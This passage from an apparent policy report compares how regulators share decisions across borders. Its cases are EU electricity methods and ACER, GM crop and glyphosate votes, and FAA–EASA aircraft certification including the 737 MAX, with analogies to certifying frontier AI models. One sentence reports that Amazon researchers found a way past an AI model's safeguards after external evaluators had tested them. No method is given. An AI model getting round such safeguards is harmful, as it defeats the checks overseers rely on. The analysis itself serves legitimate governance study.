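This was a sensible use of time, though it also looks like handing off a hard choice. If Slovakia wasn't going to change its position, four more months of talks would have achieved nothing. The other regulators had little reason to offer concessions, because they could expect to do better under ACER's two-thirds rule. Slovakia also had little reason to give in, since it could vote against the change, lose, and tell critics at home that it had been overruled.

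The threat of losing the decision to ACER gives a regulator a reason to compromise only if it expects a worse result from ACER than from a compromise. The regulators settled earlier amendments themselves, and the French regulator reports that those of the Italy North region chose in 2026 to make minor revisions to a proposal without ACER's help (CRE, 2026). The threat may explain both choices, but these were probably easier cases, and nobody can observe how the same regulators would have behaved without it.

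The evidence is better that some way of forcing a decision was necessary. When the Commission proposed creating ACER in 2007, it reported that voluntary cooperation among 27 regulators and more than 30 grid operators had not produced decisions on the difficult issues. The Commission had an interest in calling the old system a failure because it was arguing for a new agency, but the later Core disputes make its account believable.

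Regulators who refer a decision to ACER risk having it reopen points they have already agreed on. In the 2026 case, ACER also proposed changes to the wording on operational security limits, one of the nine points the regulators had agreed on, and the French regulator had to ask it to leave part of that text unchanged.

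## Genetically modified crops: what happens when governments deadlock

One EU body assesses the safety of each genetically modified (GM) crop for all 27 countries. Governments then vote on whether to approve the crop, but they almost never reach a qualified majority for or against, so the European Commission decides alone. By contrast, when energy regulators can't agree, the decision passes to an agency, where a two-thirds vote settles it.

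Most of these decisions concern imports, such as maize for animal feed. Growing a GM crop in Europe requires separate approval, which is even more contentious.

### From the safety opinion to the vote

A company that wants to sell a GM maize as food or feed applies through a national authority, which passes the file to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A panel of independent scientists assesses the risks to health and the environment, and national authorities can comment. Like the experts on the medicines committee, the panel judges only the science. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision. It may consider "legitimate factors" besides safety, but it must explain why if it disagrees with EFSA's opinion, and it rarely does disagree.

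The draft goes to a committee of Member States under the examination procedure, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out. A Commission official chairs the committee without a vote. There are three possible results:

- With a qualified majority in favour, the Commission must adopt the draft.
- With a qualified majority against, it can't adopt the draft.
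- With neither, the committee has given "no opinion". The Commission may then usually adopt the draft, but not if it concerns the health or safety of humans, animals or plants, if the underlying law rules this out, or if more than half of the states oppose it.

GM crops fall under the health exception, so the Commission cannot yet adopt a draft that receives "no opinion". It can amend the draft and resubmit it within two months, or send it to an appeal committee within one month. The *Report from the Commission on the working of committees during 2013* explains that the Commission normally chooses the appeal committee because an authorisation leaves little to amend.

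The same governments sit on the appeal committee, and the same majorities apply. The committee has two months from the referral to give its opinion. If it gives none, the Commission "may" adopt the draft. In sensitive fields such as food safety, the Commission will avoid, as far as possible, going against a "predominant position" among governments, according to the regulation's preamble, which doesn't define "predominant".

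The Commission has less freedom than the word "may" suggests. The company is entitled to a decision, and if the Commission refuses approval against EFSA's opinion, it needs reasons that a court will uphold.

### How 18 votes out of 27 can fail

Suppose the 27 governments vote on a new GM maize as follows.

| | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 18 | 48% |
| Against | 4 | 10% |
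| Abstaining | 5 | 42% |
| Needed for either result | 15 | 65% |

The supporters have three more states than they need but fall 17 percentage points short on population. The opponents fall far short of both thresholds. The result is "no opinion", although supporters outnumber opponents by more than four to one.

The five abstaining states caused this. Both thresholds are shares of the whole EU, not of the votes cast, so a government that abstains adds its population to neither side. If Germany, with about 19% of the population, were one of the five and voted yes instead, the draft would pass with 67%. If all five voted no, the opponents would still have only nine states and 52% of the population, too few to reject it. An abstention by a large country therefore hinders approval as a no vote would, but doesn't help to reject the draft.

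Germany, France and Italy, the three largest states, together have almost half the EU's population, but they can't block a draft on their own because the EU treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states.

When the committee votes in writing, by contrast, a government that neither opposes the draft nor explicitly abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing. Any member can normally stop a written vote and ask for a meeting, so this default mostly speeds up drafts that no member objects to.

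### The record

These committees rarely deadlock. They delivered 2,039 opinions across all fields in 2023, of which only 31 were "no opinion" and one was negative, according to the European Commission's *On the working of committees in 2023* (2024). But an appeal almost never resolves a deadlock. The appeal committee voted on 13 drafts in 2022 and 22 in 2023, and gave no opinion on any of them. All but two of these drafts came from the Commission's health and food safety department.

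The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten decisions on GM products that the Commission adopted in 2024. Governments had voted on each twice, between September 2023 and September 2024, and none of the 20 votes produced a qualified majority.

The deadlock didn't delay these products for long. For those first voted on in 2024, the Commission adopted the decision two to three months later. This default rule is quick and predictable, but it gives governments little reason to negotiate because everyone knows how the procedure will end.

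The European Parliament can't stop these decisions either. It may object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then review the draft but can keep it unchanged. On 26 November 2024 Parliament passed resolutions on seven of the ten authorisations, all of which the Commission had already adopted.

### Maize 1507

Deadlocks over cultivation have lasted much longer. In July 2001 Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in Spain for permission to sell an insect-resistant maize, 1507, for growing in the EU. Spain, the lead evaluator under the law at the time, reported in August 2003 that there was no scientific evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Other countries objected and did not back down, so the case passed to the Commission, which asked EFSA for its opinion. In January 2005 EFSA also found no evidence that the maize was likely to do harm.

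The law gave the Commission 120 days to settle the dispute, not counting time spent waiting for scientific advice. The Commission asked EFSA for advice again in 2006 and 2008, and EFSA confirmed its view both times. Pioneer sued the Commission in 2007. In January 2009, with that case still open, the Commission put a draft to the committee of Member States, which gave no opinion that February.

Under the rules then in force, the Commission next had to send the draft to the Council, where ministers could reject it by qualified majority. If they neither adopted nor rejected it within three months, the Commission had to authorise the maize. The Commission didn't send the draft, and Pioneer sued again in 2010.

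In *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013), the General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had failed to act. The Commission had argued that it needed time to consider its options after the split vote, that new commissioners were about to take office, and that a decision might prejudge a wider debate on GM cultivation. The judges pointed out that the Commission had approved another GM crop, the Amflora potato, on 2 March 2010. They also rejected its reliance on EFSA opinions it had requested after the deadline, because it couldn't keep asking for new scientific opinions "in a dilatory manner" to excuse the delay.

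The Commission had also claimed that Pioneer couldn't sue over a mere proposal to the Council. The Court replied that, if that were so, the Commission could block a final decision indefinitely and the company would have no remedy. A lead data protection authority that never finishes its draft can stall a case in much the same way.

By then, some of the opposition was about gaps in the evidence, not just dislike of GM crops. EFSA's later opinions recommended measures to protect butterflies and moths that the maize wasn't meant to kill. Pioneer replied that its application already covered these measures and refused to change its monitoring plan. In a question to the European Parliament (2013), a member also objected that EFSA had not considered possible risks from the maize's tolerance of a herbicide.

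In November 2013 the Commission sent the draft to the Council and announced that it would authorise the maize if ministers didn't decide, according to Agence Europe's *Commission places MON 1507 maize issue before Council* (2013). When ministers stated their positions in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it. Germany, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic abstained. Each country then had a fixed number of votes, and the 19 opponents had 210 of the 352, short of the 260 needed to reject the draft. The abstaining countries had 65. If Germany and any two of the others had voted no, the Council would have rejected the maize.

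The Commission was now supposed to authorise a crop that two-thirds of governments opposed. Instead, in 2017 it put a new draft to the committee and then to the appeal committee, and neither gave an opinion. It appears never to have authorised maize 1507 for cultivation. Pioneer's victory in court had forced the Commission to take the next step in the procedure, but not to complete it.

The Commission also lost a case over the Amflora potato, which it had authorised after governments deadlocked. In December 2013 the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-240/10 Hungary v Commission* (2013) annulled the authorisation for breach of procedure. After the deadlock, the Commission had obtained a new EFSA opinion and relied on it in its final decision without putting the changed draft to a vote. When governments deadlock, the Commission may adopt only the draft they have seen.

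### Opting out of cultivation

Before 2015, a government that wanted to keep an authorised GM crop out of its fields had to claim a safety risk. Several did, and EFSA repeatedly found that their evidence didn't justify a ban. Directive (EU) 2015/412 let governments refuse openly on grounds other than safety.

While an application is pending, a country can ask for its territory to be excluded from the authorisation. If the company doesn't object within 30 days, the exclusion takes effect. If it objects, the country can pass its own ban, on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy, economic effects or keeping GM material out of other crops. These grounds must not contradict EFSA's assessment of environmental risk.

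Legislators gave countries until October 2015 to use the first route for crops already authorised or awaiting a decision. Seventeen Member States excluded their whole territory. Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom, then still a member, excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies didn't object. The exclusions mainly affected MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that was the only GM crop European farmers were growing, mostly in Spain.

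The directive split the decision in two. EFSA's safety assessment still applies everywhere, but permission to grow the crop covers only the countries that accept it. That seems reasonable, because each country should be able to decide how it farms, and a maize field stays within one country even if its pollen and seed can cross a border.

Letting governments keep GM crops out of their own fields didn't end the deadlock. By the 2017 votes on maize 1507, most had already done so and had little to lose by letting Spanish farmers grow it, but they still didn't produce a majority. Some may have cared about the crop's effects elsewhere, and others probably didn't want to be seen supporting any GM crop.

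The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed in April 2015, but Parliament rejected it that October. The European Commission (2025) listed the proposal for withdrawal in a draft of its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement. A national ban on feed is much harder to confine to one country than a ban on cultivation, because it would interfere with trade across the whole single market. Frontier models are more like feed, since they are also hard to keep out of a single country.

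### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, goes through the same voting procedure as GM crops. Its EU approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023. That July, EFSA reported no critical areas of concern but noted gaps in the data. The Commission proposed a ten-year renewal.

The committee gave no opinion in October, and the appeal committee gave none in November. In the second vote, 17 states reportedly supported the renewal, and Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg opposed it. Seven abstained, including Germany, France and Italy. There were enough states in favour, but they represented too little of the population, about 42%. On 28 November the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033, with some new conditions.

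Far more governments opposed maize 1507 than supported it, and far more supported glyphosate than opposed it, but both votes ended in deadlock and left the decision to the Commission.

### Who is avoiding the decision?

The European Commission presents itself as the victim of this procedure because it has to authorise products that governments won't support and then takes the blame for imposing them. In 2017 it proposed changes to give politically sensitive decisions "wider political accountability and ownership".

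The other reading is that governments bring about this outcome deliberately. A minister who abstains can tell farmers that the product is available and tell environmental groups that the European Commission approved it. France's president promised in 2017 to end the use of glyphosate within three years, but in 2023 France abstained on renewing its approval for ten years.

Keeping votes secret makes this easier. In June 2023 the General Court annulled a Commission decision refusing access to documents that showed how individual countries voted in a committee. The Commission appealed, even though it had proposed in 2017 to publish countries' votes in a different body, the appeal committee.

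Blame avoidance explains many abstentions, but not all. Germany abstained on glyphosate because its coalition parties disagreed, and the abstention reflected that disagreement fairly accurately. The Commission also has more discretion than its complaint suggests. The law lets it weigh factors other than safety, and it avoided authorising maize 1507 for well over a decade. It seems that the rules let both sides avoid responsibility, and that governments do so more easily because their votes attract less attention.

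### Attempts to change the vote

The 2017 proposal focused on the appeal committee. It would have made each government's vote public, as European Sources Online notes, and allowed a further meeting of ministers after a deadlock, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)85* (2017). The Commission could also have asked the Council for a non-binding opinion.

The biggest change was to count only the governments that voted for or against, as long as more than half of the Member States did so. In the hypothetical vote on the new maize, the supporters would then be 18 of the 22 states that took a side, with 83% of the population of those 22, and the draft would pass. Glyphosate would have passed easily. On the positions of February 2014, maize 1507 would have failed, because 19 of the 24 governments that took a side opposed it, and they had roughly 68% of the population of those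 24 countries. The change would have made abstaining neutral without favouring approval or refusal as such, so a large country that wanted to stop a product would have had to vote against it.

Changing the rules required governments to give up a convenient way to avoid deciding, and they did not agree. The Commission reported no progress in 2023 because Parliament and the Council still disagreed widely. Its October 2025 description of the procedure still contained the old rules.

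Legislators have had more success in removing products from the procedure. In December 2025 negotiators provisionally agreed to deregulate some GM plants. *The European Commission as absolute ruler over GMO and pesticide legislation?* (Meunier, 2026) criticises this agreement and plans for authorisations that never expire. Four of the ten GM decisions in 2024 were renewals, so permanent authorisations would spare governments many votes but would not bring them closer to agreement.

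## Aircraft: recognition between countries with no common authority

When EU governments deadlock over whether to approve a crop, the European Commission decides. No institution can do that for the United States and the EU, yet each relies on most of the other's safety work when it approves foreign aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cooperate under a 2008 agreement, although each makes its own final decision. The arrangement avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

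### Type certificates and the Chicago Convention

A type certificate is an authority's approval of a design, meaning the drawings and specifications that define a model of aircraft, engine or propeller. One type certificate covers every jet that Boeing builds to the same design. Each finished jet also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the jet is safe to operate. A frontier model would need only something like a type certificate, because every copy of its weights is identical.

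The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires countries to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards used to issue them meet an agreed minimum. An American-registered jet can therefore land in Paris without a European certificate. This duty doesn't cover type certificates, which approve an aircraft's design, so EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has to approve a new Boeing design before a French airline can register the aircraft in France.

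Annex 8 to the Convention requires the authority of the country of design to resolve safety problems that appear in service and to tell other countries which modifications, limits or inspections it considers necessary. The country where the aircraft is registered then decides what its own airlines must do.

### How much the second authority checks

FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out the detailed rules between the two authorities. The current edition, Revision 7, took effect in November 2023, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page. The "certificating authority" leads the evaluation, and is the FAA for American designs and EASA for European ones. The importing authority gives the certificating authority's findings the same validity as its own, and does one of three things.

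| Route | What it covers | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, most repair designs, standard equipment, and "basic" changes that need no new or revised certificate | Nothing; the foreign approval counts as its own |
| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that do need a certificate, and most new propellers and piston engines | Issues its own certificate within 15 or 20 working days, without a technical check |
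| Technical validation | New aircraft and jet engines, and "non-basic" changes | Examines selected points, then issues its own certificate |

A change is non-basic if, for example, it involves new technology, uses existing technology in a new way, requires an exemption from the normal rules or affects a subject on the importing authority's published list of safety concerns.

Even a technical validation is much narrower than a second full evaluation. The importing authority's work plan should cover only the features that made the project non-basic. The authority needs a justification and its own management's approval before it reads a test report. Its pilots can fly the aircraft to get to know it, but not to repeat the home authority's tests. For everything outside the plan, the home authority confirms that the design meets both sides' rules.

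The home authority also decides whether a project is basic. An importing authority that disagrees can mark the file for a later audit, but it has to follow the classification in the meantime. This seems the riskiest rule in the document, because the home authority decides whether anyone checks its work.

As a partial safeguard, each authority audits a yearly sample of the approvals it accepted without review. It can't normally use an audit to reopen a certificate unless the audit reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules, so the audits mainly improve the handling of later projects.

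### Disagreements and the right to refuse

If EASA and the FAA disagree about what a rule means, EASA's interpretation prevails for European requirements and the FAA's for American ones. This lets them resolve disagreements about interpretation without a common court, but it can't settle a dispute about whether a test was good enough.

Project managers take such disputes to their superiors, level by level, up to a Certification Oversight Board made up of managers from both authorities. The procedures set no voting rule, deadline or default outcome for the Board. If it can't agree, the importing authority can presumably withhold its certificate, which keeps the product out of the importing country.

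Once an aircraft is in service, the authority in the country of design deals with dangers by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that can require a repair, an inspection or a grounding. The importing country's authority normally follows with its own directive. If it wants to go further, it should first consult the design country's authority, which can object in writing. The importing authority considers any objection but can still act alone.

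Each authority therefore recognizes the other's approvals but can refuse to accept one. It keeps that right after approval, so neither authority can force the other to keep an aircraft flying.

### The approval of the 737 MAX

The MAX is an updated version of a jet that Boeing has built since the 1960s. Its engines are larger and sit further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that adjusted the tail to push the nose down, making the aircraft feel more like older 737s.

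MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. The FAA's later review (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. American law lets approved companies carry out certification tasks on the FAA's behalf, through a unit of their own employees who represent the agency. Boeing's unit checked that parts of the design met the rules and issued airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA kept some design questions for its own specialists.

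Both the FAA and EASA approved the MAX in March 2017. EASA carried out a validation, but it relied on the FAA for the parts of the aircraft it hadn't chosen to examine. MCAS appears to have been one of those parts, since Boeing hadn't presented it as a critical system.

The revised procedures of September 2017 came six months after the approval, so they cannot be blamed for it. Aviation Today (2017) described them as widening acceptance "without technical involvement" by the second authority. They show only that both authorities wanted fewer checks, a policy that continued after the first crash and, briefly, after the second. On 22 March 2019, 12 days after the second crash, the FAA cut its list of special safety concerns for small aircraft from 61 items to nine (FAA, *Non-Basic Classification Criteria And Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List*, 2019).

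The more basic problem was that an importing authority gets most of its information from the home authority, which gets most of its own from the manufacturer. If the FAA didn't understand MCAS, it couldn't warn EASA about it. Many countries had approved the MAX by 2018, but their approvals rested largely on the FAA's evaluation, so together they were little better evidence of safety than the FAA's approval alone.

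### Two crashes and three groundings

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive, summarised in the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The directive revised the flight manual to give pilots a procedure for when the tail moves by itself, but left the software unchanged. Foreign authorities generally relied on this remedy and let the MAX keep flying.

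On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. China, whose airlines had nearly 100 of the aircraft, grounded them the next day. EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data on the flight path.

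The country mainly responsible for the design was therefore one of the last to act. EASA had used its right to go further than the home authority, the FAA, and did not have to wait for its consent.

In fairness to the FAA, little was known on 11 March beyond the fact that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. If the second crash had turned out to have an unrelated cause, China would have grounded its fleet unnecessarily. But waiting risked a third crash, so grounding first and investigating afterwards seems the better choice, even on the evidence available then.

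### The findings of the joint review

In spring 2019 the FAA asked an international panel of experts to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. The members came from the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bellamy (2019). The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October.

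The panel found failures at both the company and the regulator. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. In the documents it submitted, Boeing never evaluated the software "as a complete and integrated function", according to the panel, as quoted by Reuters. An expert who read one part of the file might not have learned how MCAS affected the rest of the aircraft.

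The FAA had too few specialists on the 737 MAX project, and they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that because of this and its "limited involvement", the agency couldn't properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The agency had also followed outdated procedures and failed to apply its own rules, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

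AVweb's *Review Panel* rightly sums up the main criticism as excessive delegation, but delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. EASA also relies on approved manufacturers for part of its work, and the FAA recognises that system. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer has enough experts to judge which questions it can safely hand over. The same could happen to an AI authority that relied on a developer's own tests because the developer employed most of the people able to run them.

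The panel wanted to improve the certification system rather than replace it, and it could not impose its recommendations. But it let foreign experts examine the FAA's work as a whole, which ordinary validation had not done. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the report a blow to the FAA's long-established position as the world's leading aviation regulator.

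### Three returns to service

Boeing's main remedy was new software. MCAS now compares two sensors, doesn't activate if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once for each steep climb it detects. Each authority decided separately whether that was enough.

| | Grounded | Allowed to return | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software, separated wiring, revised manuals and simulator training for pilots |
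| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Much the same, plus permission for pilots to silence a false stall warning and a temporary ban on some high-precision landings |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Modifications much like the American ones, after China's own review of the design changes and pilot training |

EASA refused to leave approval of Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX to the FAA. It conducted its own review, which covered more of the flight controls than MCAS alone, and flew the aircraft itself. Even so, Europe cleared the aircraft to fly only ten weeks after the United States did. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of angle-of-attack data, in case the two sensors disagreed.

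The second review added few European conditions, but the changes foreign regulators had pressed for improved the aircraft for Americans too. In December 2022 the US Congress required both the additional angle data and a way to silence false warnings across the MAX fleet, with a deadline tied to the approval of the MAX 10, the largest version.

China's delay is harder to explain by safety alone. Its authority took a year longer than the FAA to accept a very similar set of modifications, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until 13 January 2023. The pandemic had greatly reduced air travel in China, and the country was in a trade dispute with the United States. Either could have made the Chinese government less eager to bring back an American jet. No common body could ask China to justify the delay or impose a deadline.

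### What changed in law and in practice

Congress changed American certification law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Before the FAA can delegate a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

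These new legal requirements significantly prolonged the approval of the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, which the FAA certified only on 3 August 2026, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

EASA also became stricter in practice, taking a closer interest in Boeing's later designs. The training company Sassofia (2026) calls this approach "Trust but Verify". The written procedures changed less. FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2019), the edition in force at the time of the second crash, treated one authority's finding as if the other had made it. Revision 7 uses the term "recommendation for a finding", which leaves the finding itself to the importing authority, at least on paper. But the recommendation has the same validity as the old finding, and under both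 editions the authorities record their working hours so that they can reduce the second authority's involvement.

In an undated joint statement on small aircraft and helicopters, the FAA and EASA agreed to rely on each other more for lower-risk projects and concentrate on innovative, higher-risk ones. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. But it wouldn't necessarily have caught the problems with MCAS, because the people who approved that system didn't realise how dangerous it was.

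### How far trust had recovered by 2026

The next MAX emergency came in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded aircraft with the same panel the next day and EASA then adopted its order, which is the normal sequence. The FAA's response may have restored some confidence in its willingness to act, but the incident also exposed poor quality control in Boeing's factories.

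The FAA took longer to trust Boeing again. It had withdrawn the company's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 it began a trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Inspectors found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, so the FAA fully restored Boeing's right on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

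This was a good way to rebuild trust, because it compared the company's work with the regulator's on the same product. AI authorities could test a new lead evaluator in the same way, by having an experienced one assess some of the same models. But the Boeing experiment covered only the last inspection of finished aircraft, so it provided no evidence on whether Boeing's staff could judge a new design, which was the task that went wrong with MCAS.

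Eight years after the first crash, relations are cooperative again, but Canada and Europe still make their own checks before accepting a new version of the MAX, rather than relying on the FAA's certificate alone. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Canada expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks. EASA's director has called its own validation a priority and reported "very good progress", according to CAPA's *Boeing reports certification progress for 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 and 777-9*.

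### Were the separate groundings a failure or a safeguard?

The case can be read as an argument for a common authority. Recognition spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Then, with no one to decide for all of them, countries took more than a year to agree that the repaired aircraft could fly. On 12 March 2019 a passenger could board a MAX in Chicago but not in Frankfurt, although the aircraft and the evidence were the same.

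The opposing reading is that the separate powers worked as a safeguard. China and the EU could ground the MAX because they didn't need American agreement. If a joint procedure had bound them to follow the FAA as lead evaluator, they might have had to wait until the FAA was convinced. Their decisions probably also put pressure on the FAA, which was increasingly isolated by the time it changed its position.

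This second reading seems right about the groundings but not about the approvals. Foreign authorities could have examined MCAS in 2017 or grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, but they did neither. They had the legal power to refuse but lacked the information they needed to know they should.

A joint procedure could keep the safeguard by letting each country suspend a product in an emergency, as EU medicines law does. But a suspension cannot recall weights that have already been published, so proposals to certify AI models like aircraft would need a stronger check before release than the one EASA made in 2017. At a minimum, the second evaluator should choose for itself what to examine and get its information directly from the developer.

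## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Foreign approvals of the 737 MAX depended on one authority's evaluation, and that authority had relied heavily on the manufacturer. Most of the other arrangements start similarly, with a company supplying most of the evidence, one or two authorities studying it closely, and the rest reading their reports. The arrangements differ much more in what happens when someone disagrees.

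| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Grounds for objection | Decision rule | Time limit | Default rule | Who signs | Who can appeal | Main recorded weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: models | AI Office, if it chooses | National authorities have no formal objection | Commission decides | None | Model can be released | Commission | Developer | Depends on one office's staff |
| EU AI Act: national bans on systems | Authority that starts the case | None listed | Commission decides disputes | 3 months to object; 6 months in total | Without objection, the ban spreads | National authority; Commission if disputed | Company; losing country | No power over models |
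| US review of models | NSA and other agencies | None published | No formal decision | Up to 30 days' access | Release remains lawful | Nobody | Nobody, under the order | Secret criteria |
| New medicines in the EU | Two national teams | Any scientific ground | Majority of expert committee, then Commission | 210 active days for the opinion | No approval | Commission | Company | Slow for some important drugs |
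| Medicines one EU country assesses | Country the company picks | Potential serious risk to public health | Consensus, then Commission | 90 days, then 60 to settle disputes | Dispute goes to EMA | Each country | Company | Company picks its evaluator |
| African joint medicine reviews | Two lead assessors or authorities | Each country sets its own | Joint recommendation, then national decisions | About 3 months for national step | None | Each country | Company, under national law | Late national registration |
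| Data protection | Lead authority | Breach or remedy, with a significant risk | Two-thirds, later simple majority | None for drafts until 2027; 4 weeks to object | Without objection, the draft binds all | Lead authority | Company | Lead can delay its draft |
| Electricity | Regional regulators, then ACER | None required | Unanimity, then two-thirds at ACER | 6 months, then 6 more | Decision passes to ACER | Regulators or ACER | Regulators and companies directly concerned | Years of litigation |
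| GM crops | EFSA | None required | Qualified majority | 2 months on appeal | Commission decides | Commission | Company; governments | Permanent deadlock |
| Aircraft | Home authority, with selected checks abroad | Importing side's own rules | Each authority decides | None for disputes | No certificate | Each authority | Manufacturer, under domestic law | Foreign checks missed MCAS |

### A small and uneven sample

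These cases are well documented, and most have a formal way of dealing with disagreement, so they are not a random sample. Schemes that governments discussed and abandoned leave fewer records, so the table probably makes joint decisions look easier to set up than they are. The evidence within each case has the opposite bias, because court judgments and crash investigations describe what went wrong.

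The rows aren't independent either, because seven of the ten come from EU law and share a Commission, a court system and largely the same governments. The sectors also differ in ways unrelated to institutional design. For example, delay hurts a drug company but usually benefits a messaging service, and European medicines agencies have far more staff than most of their African counterparts.

Governments now vote under the examination procedure on both new medicines and GM crops, but the results differ so much by sector that the voting rule alone can't explain them. For medicines, the vote seems close to a formality. *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) reported that under the older rules the governments' committee usually didn't discuss the drafts. On GM products, the European Commission found that governments had never produced a qualified majority for or against.

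### A second evaluation

Two separate evaluations should catch more problems than one, and the cases mostly support this. In the WhatsApp dispute, other regulators corrected the Irish regulator's view of hashed phone numbers. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards after British evaluators had spent weeks helping to test them.

A second evaluator who works from the first one's file can correct its reasoning but cannot fill gaps in its evidence. Germany and Hungary lost two objections in the WhatsApp case because Ireland had never collected the evidence they needed. EASA's 2017 check of the MAX had the same limitation. Its own review after the crashes did not, and it led to further improvements.

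EMA and the FDA usually reach the same decision after separate evaluations, but this is only weak evidence against the proposition, because an evaluator can find a serious flaw that changes the label or the follow-up studies and still approve the drug. The best test would be how often one of EMA's paired teams finds a major problem that the other missed, though there seem to be no published figures on this.

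### Narrow grounds for objection

Limiting the grounds for objection appears to keep disputes rare. In data protection, and when one EU country assesses a medicine for others, objections must meet a legal test, and few disputes reach a binding decision. Electricity regulators and governments voting on GM crops need no particular grounds to object, and they often disagree.

An earlier European scheme for medicines suggests another explanation. From 1975, a company with one national approval could ask five other countries to recognise it. Those countries had 120 days to approve or object, after which a committee of experts had 60 days to give an opinion. The objecting country could overrule that opinion. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) recounts that national regulators objected to one another's approvals almost routinely, even after a reform in 1983.

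Under the later system, an objecting country can lose. Sabel and Zeitlin cite two rival explanations for why few arbitrations followed. The political scientist Daniel Kelemen thinks the threat of arbitration persuaded countries to accept approvals. Jürgen Feick, another scholar of drug regulation, thinks companies often withdrew their applications when countries objected, to avoid a delay and a possible defeat. Only Kelemen's explanation describes countries coming to accept one another's work, but both concern what happens after an objection, and neither depends on narrow grounds for objecting.

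The proposition therefore has only weak support. The permitted ground for medicines is also wider than it sounds. Having few disputes isn't always a good sign. For example, the FAA and EASA had no public dispute about MCAS in 2017 because EASA hadn't examined it.

### Deadlines and default rules

The 1975 medicines scheme had deadlines but no effective way to end a dispute, and Majone reports that decisions took much longer than the law allowed. African national authorities also often miss their target for registering a medicine after a joint review, and nothing happens automatically when they do. These cases support the claim that a deadline works only with a default rule.

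EMA is the main exception. If it is late, the medicine stays off the market, which hurts the company and patients more than the agency. Yet Majone, writing five years after EMA opened, described a tight timetable with strict deadlines. EMA's wish for a good international reputation may explain this better than the rule that keeps a medicine off the market until it is approved.

A default also has to take effect without further action by a reluctant body. The Commission was supposed to authorise maize 1507 after governments failed to decide, but it appears never to have done so. ACER's power over a regional method is more reliable because the decision passes to ACER when the regulators' time runs out.

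Reaching a decision is still different from reaching an agreement. Sabel and Zeitlin explain the difference with the "penalty default", which Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed for contract law. Suppose the law makes a seller liable only for losses it could have foreseen. A buyer who would suffer an unusually large loss then has a reason to warn the seller and negotiate special terms. The rule works because it puts pressure on the buyer, who has the information.

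A penalty default between regulators has to be an outcome they all fear more than a compromise. Sabel and Zeitlin's example is a 2003 EU law under which a committee could impose electricity rules by qualified majority if a voluntary forum deadlocked. The default for GM crops puts much less pressure on governments, because many seem content to let the Commission decide.

### Votes among experts

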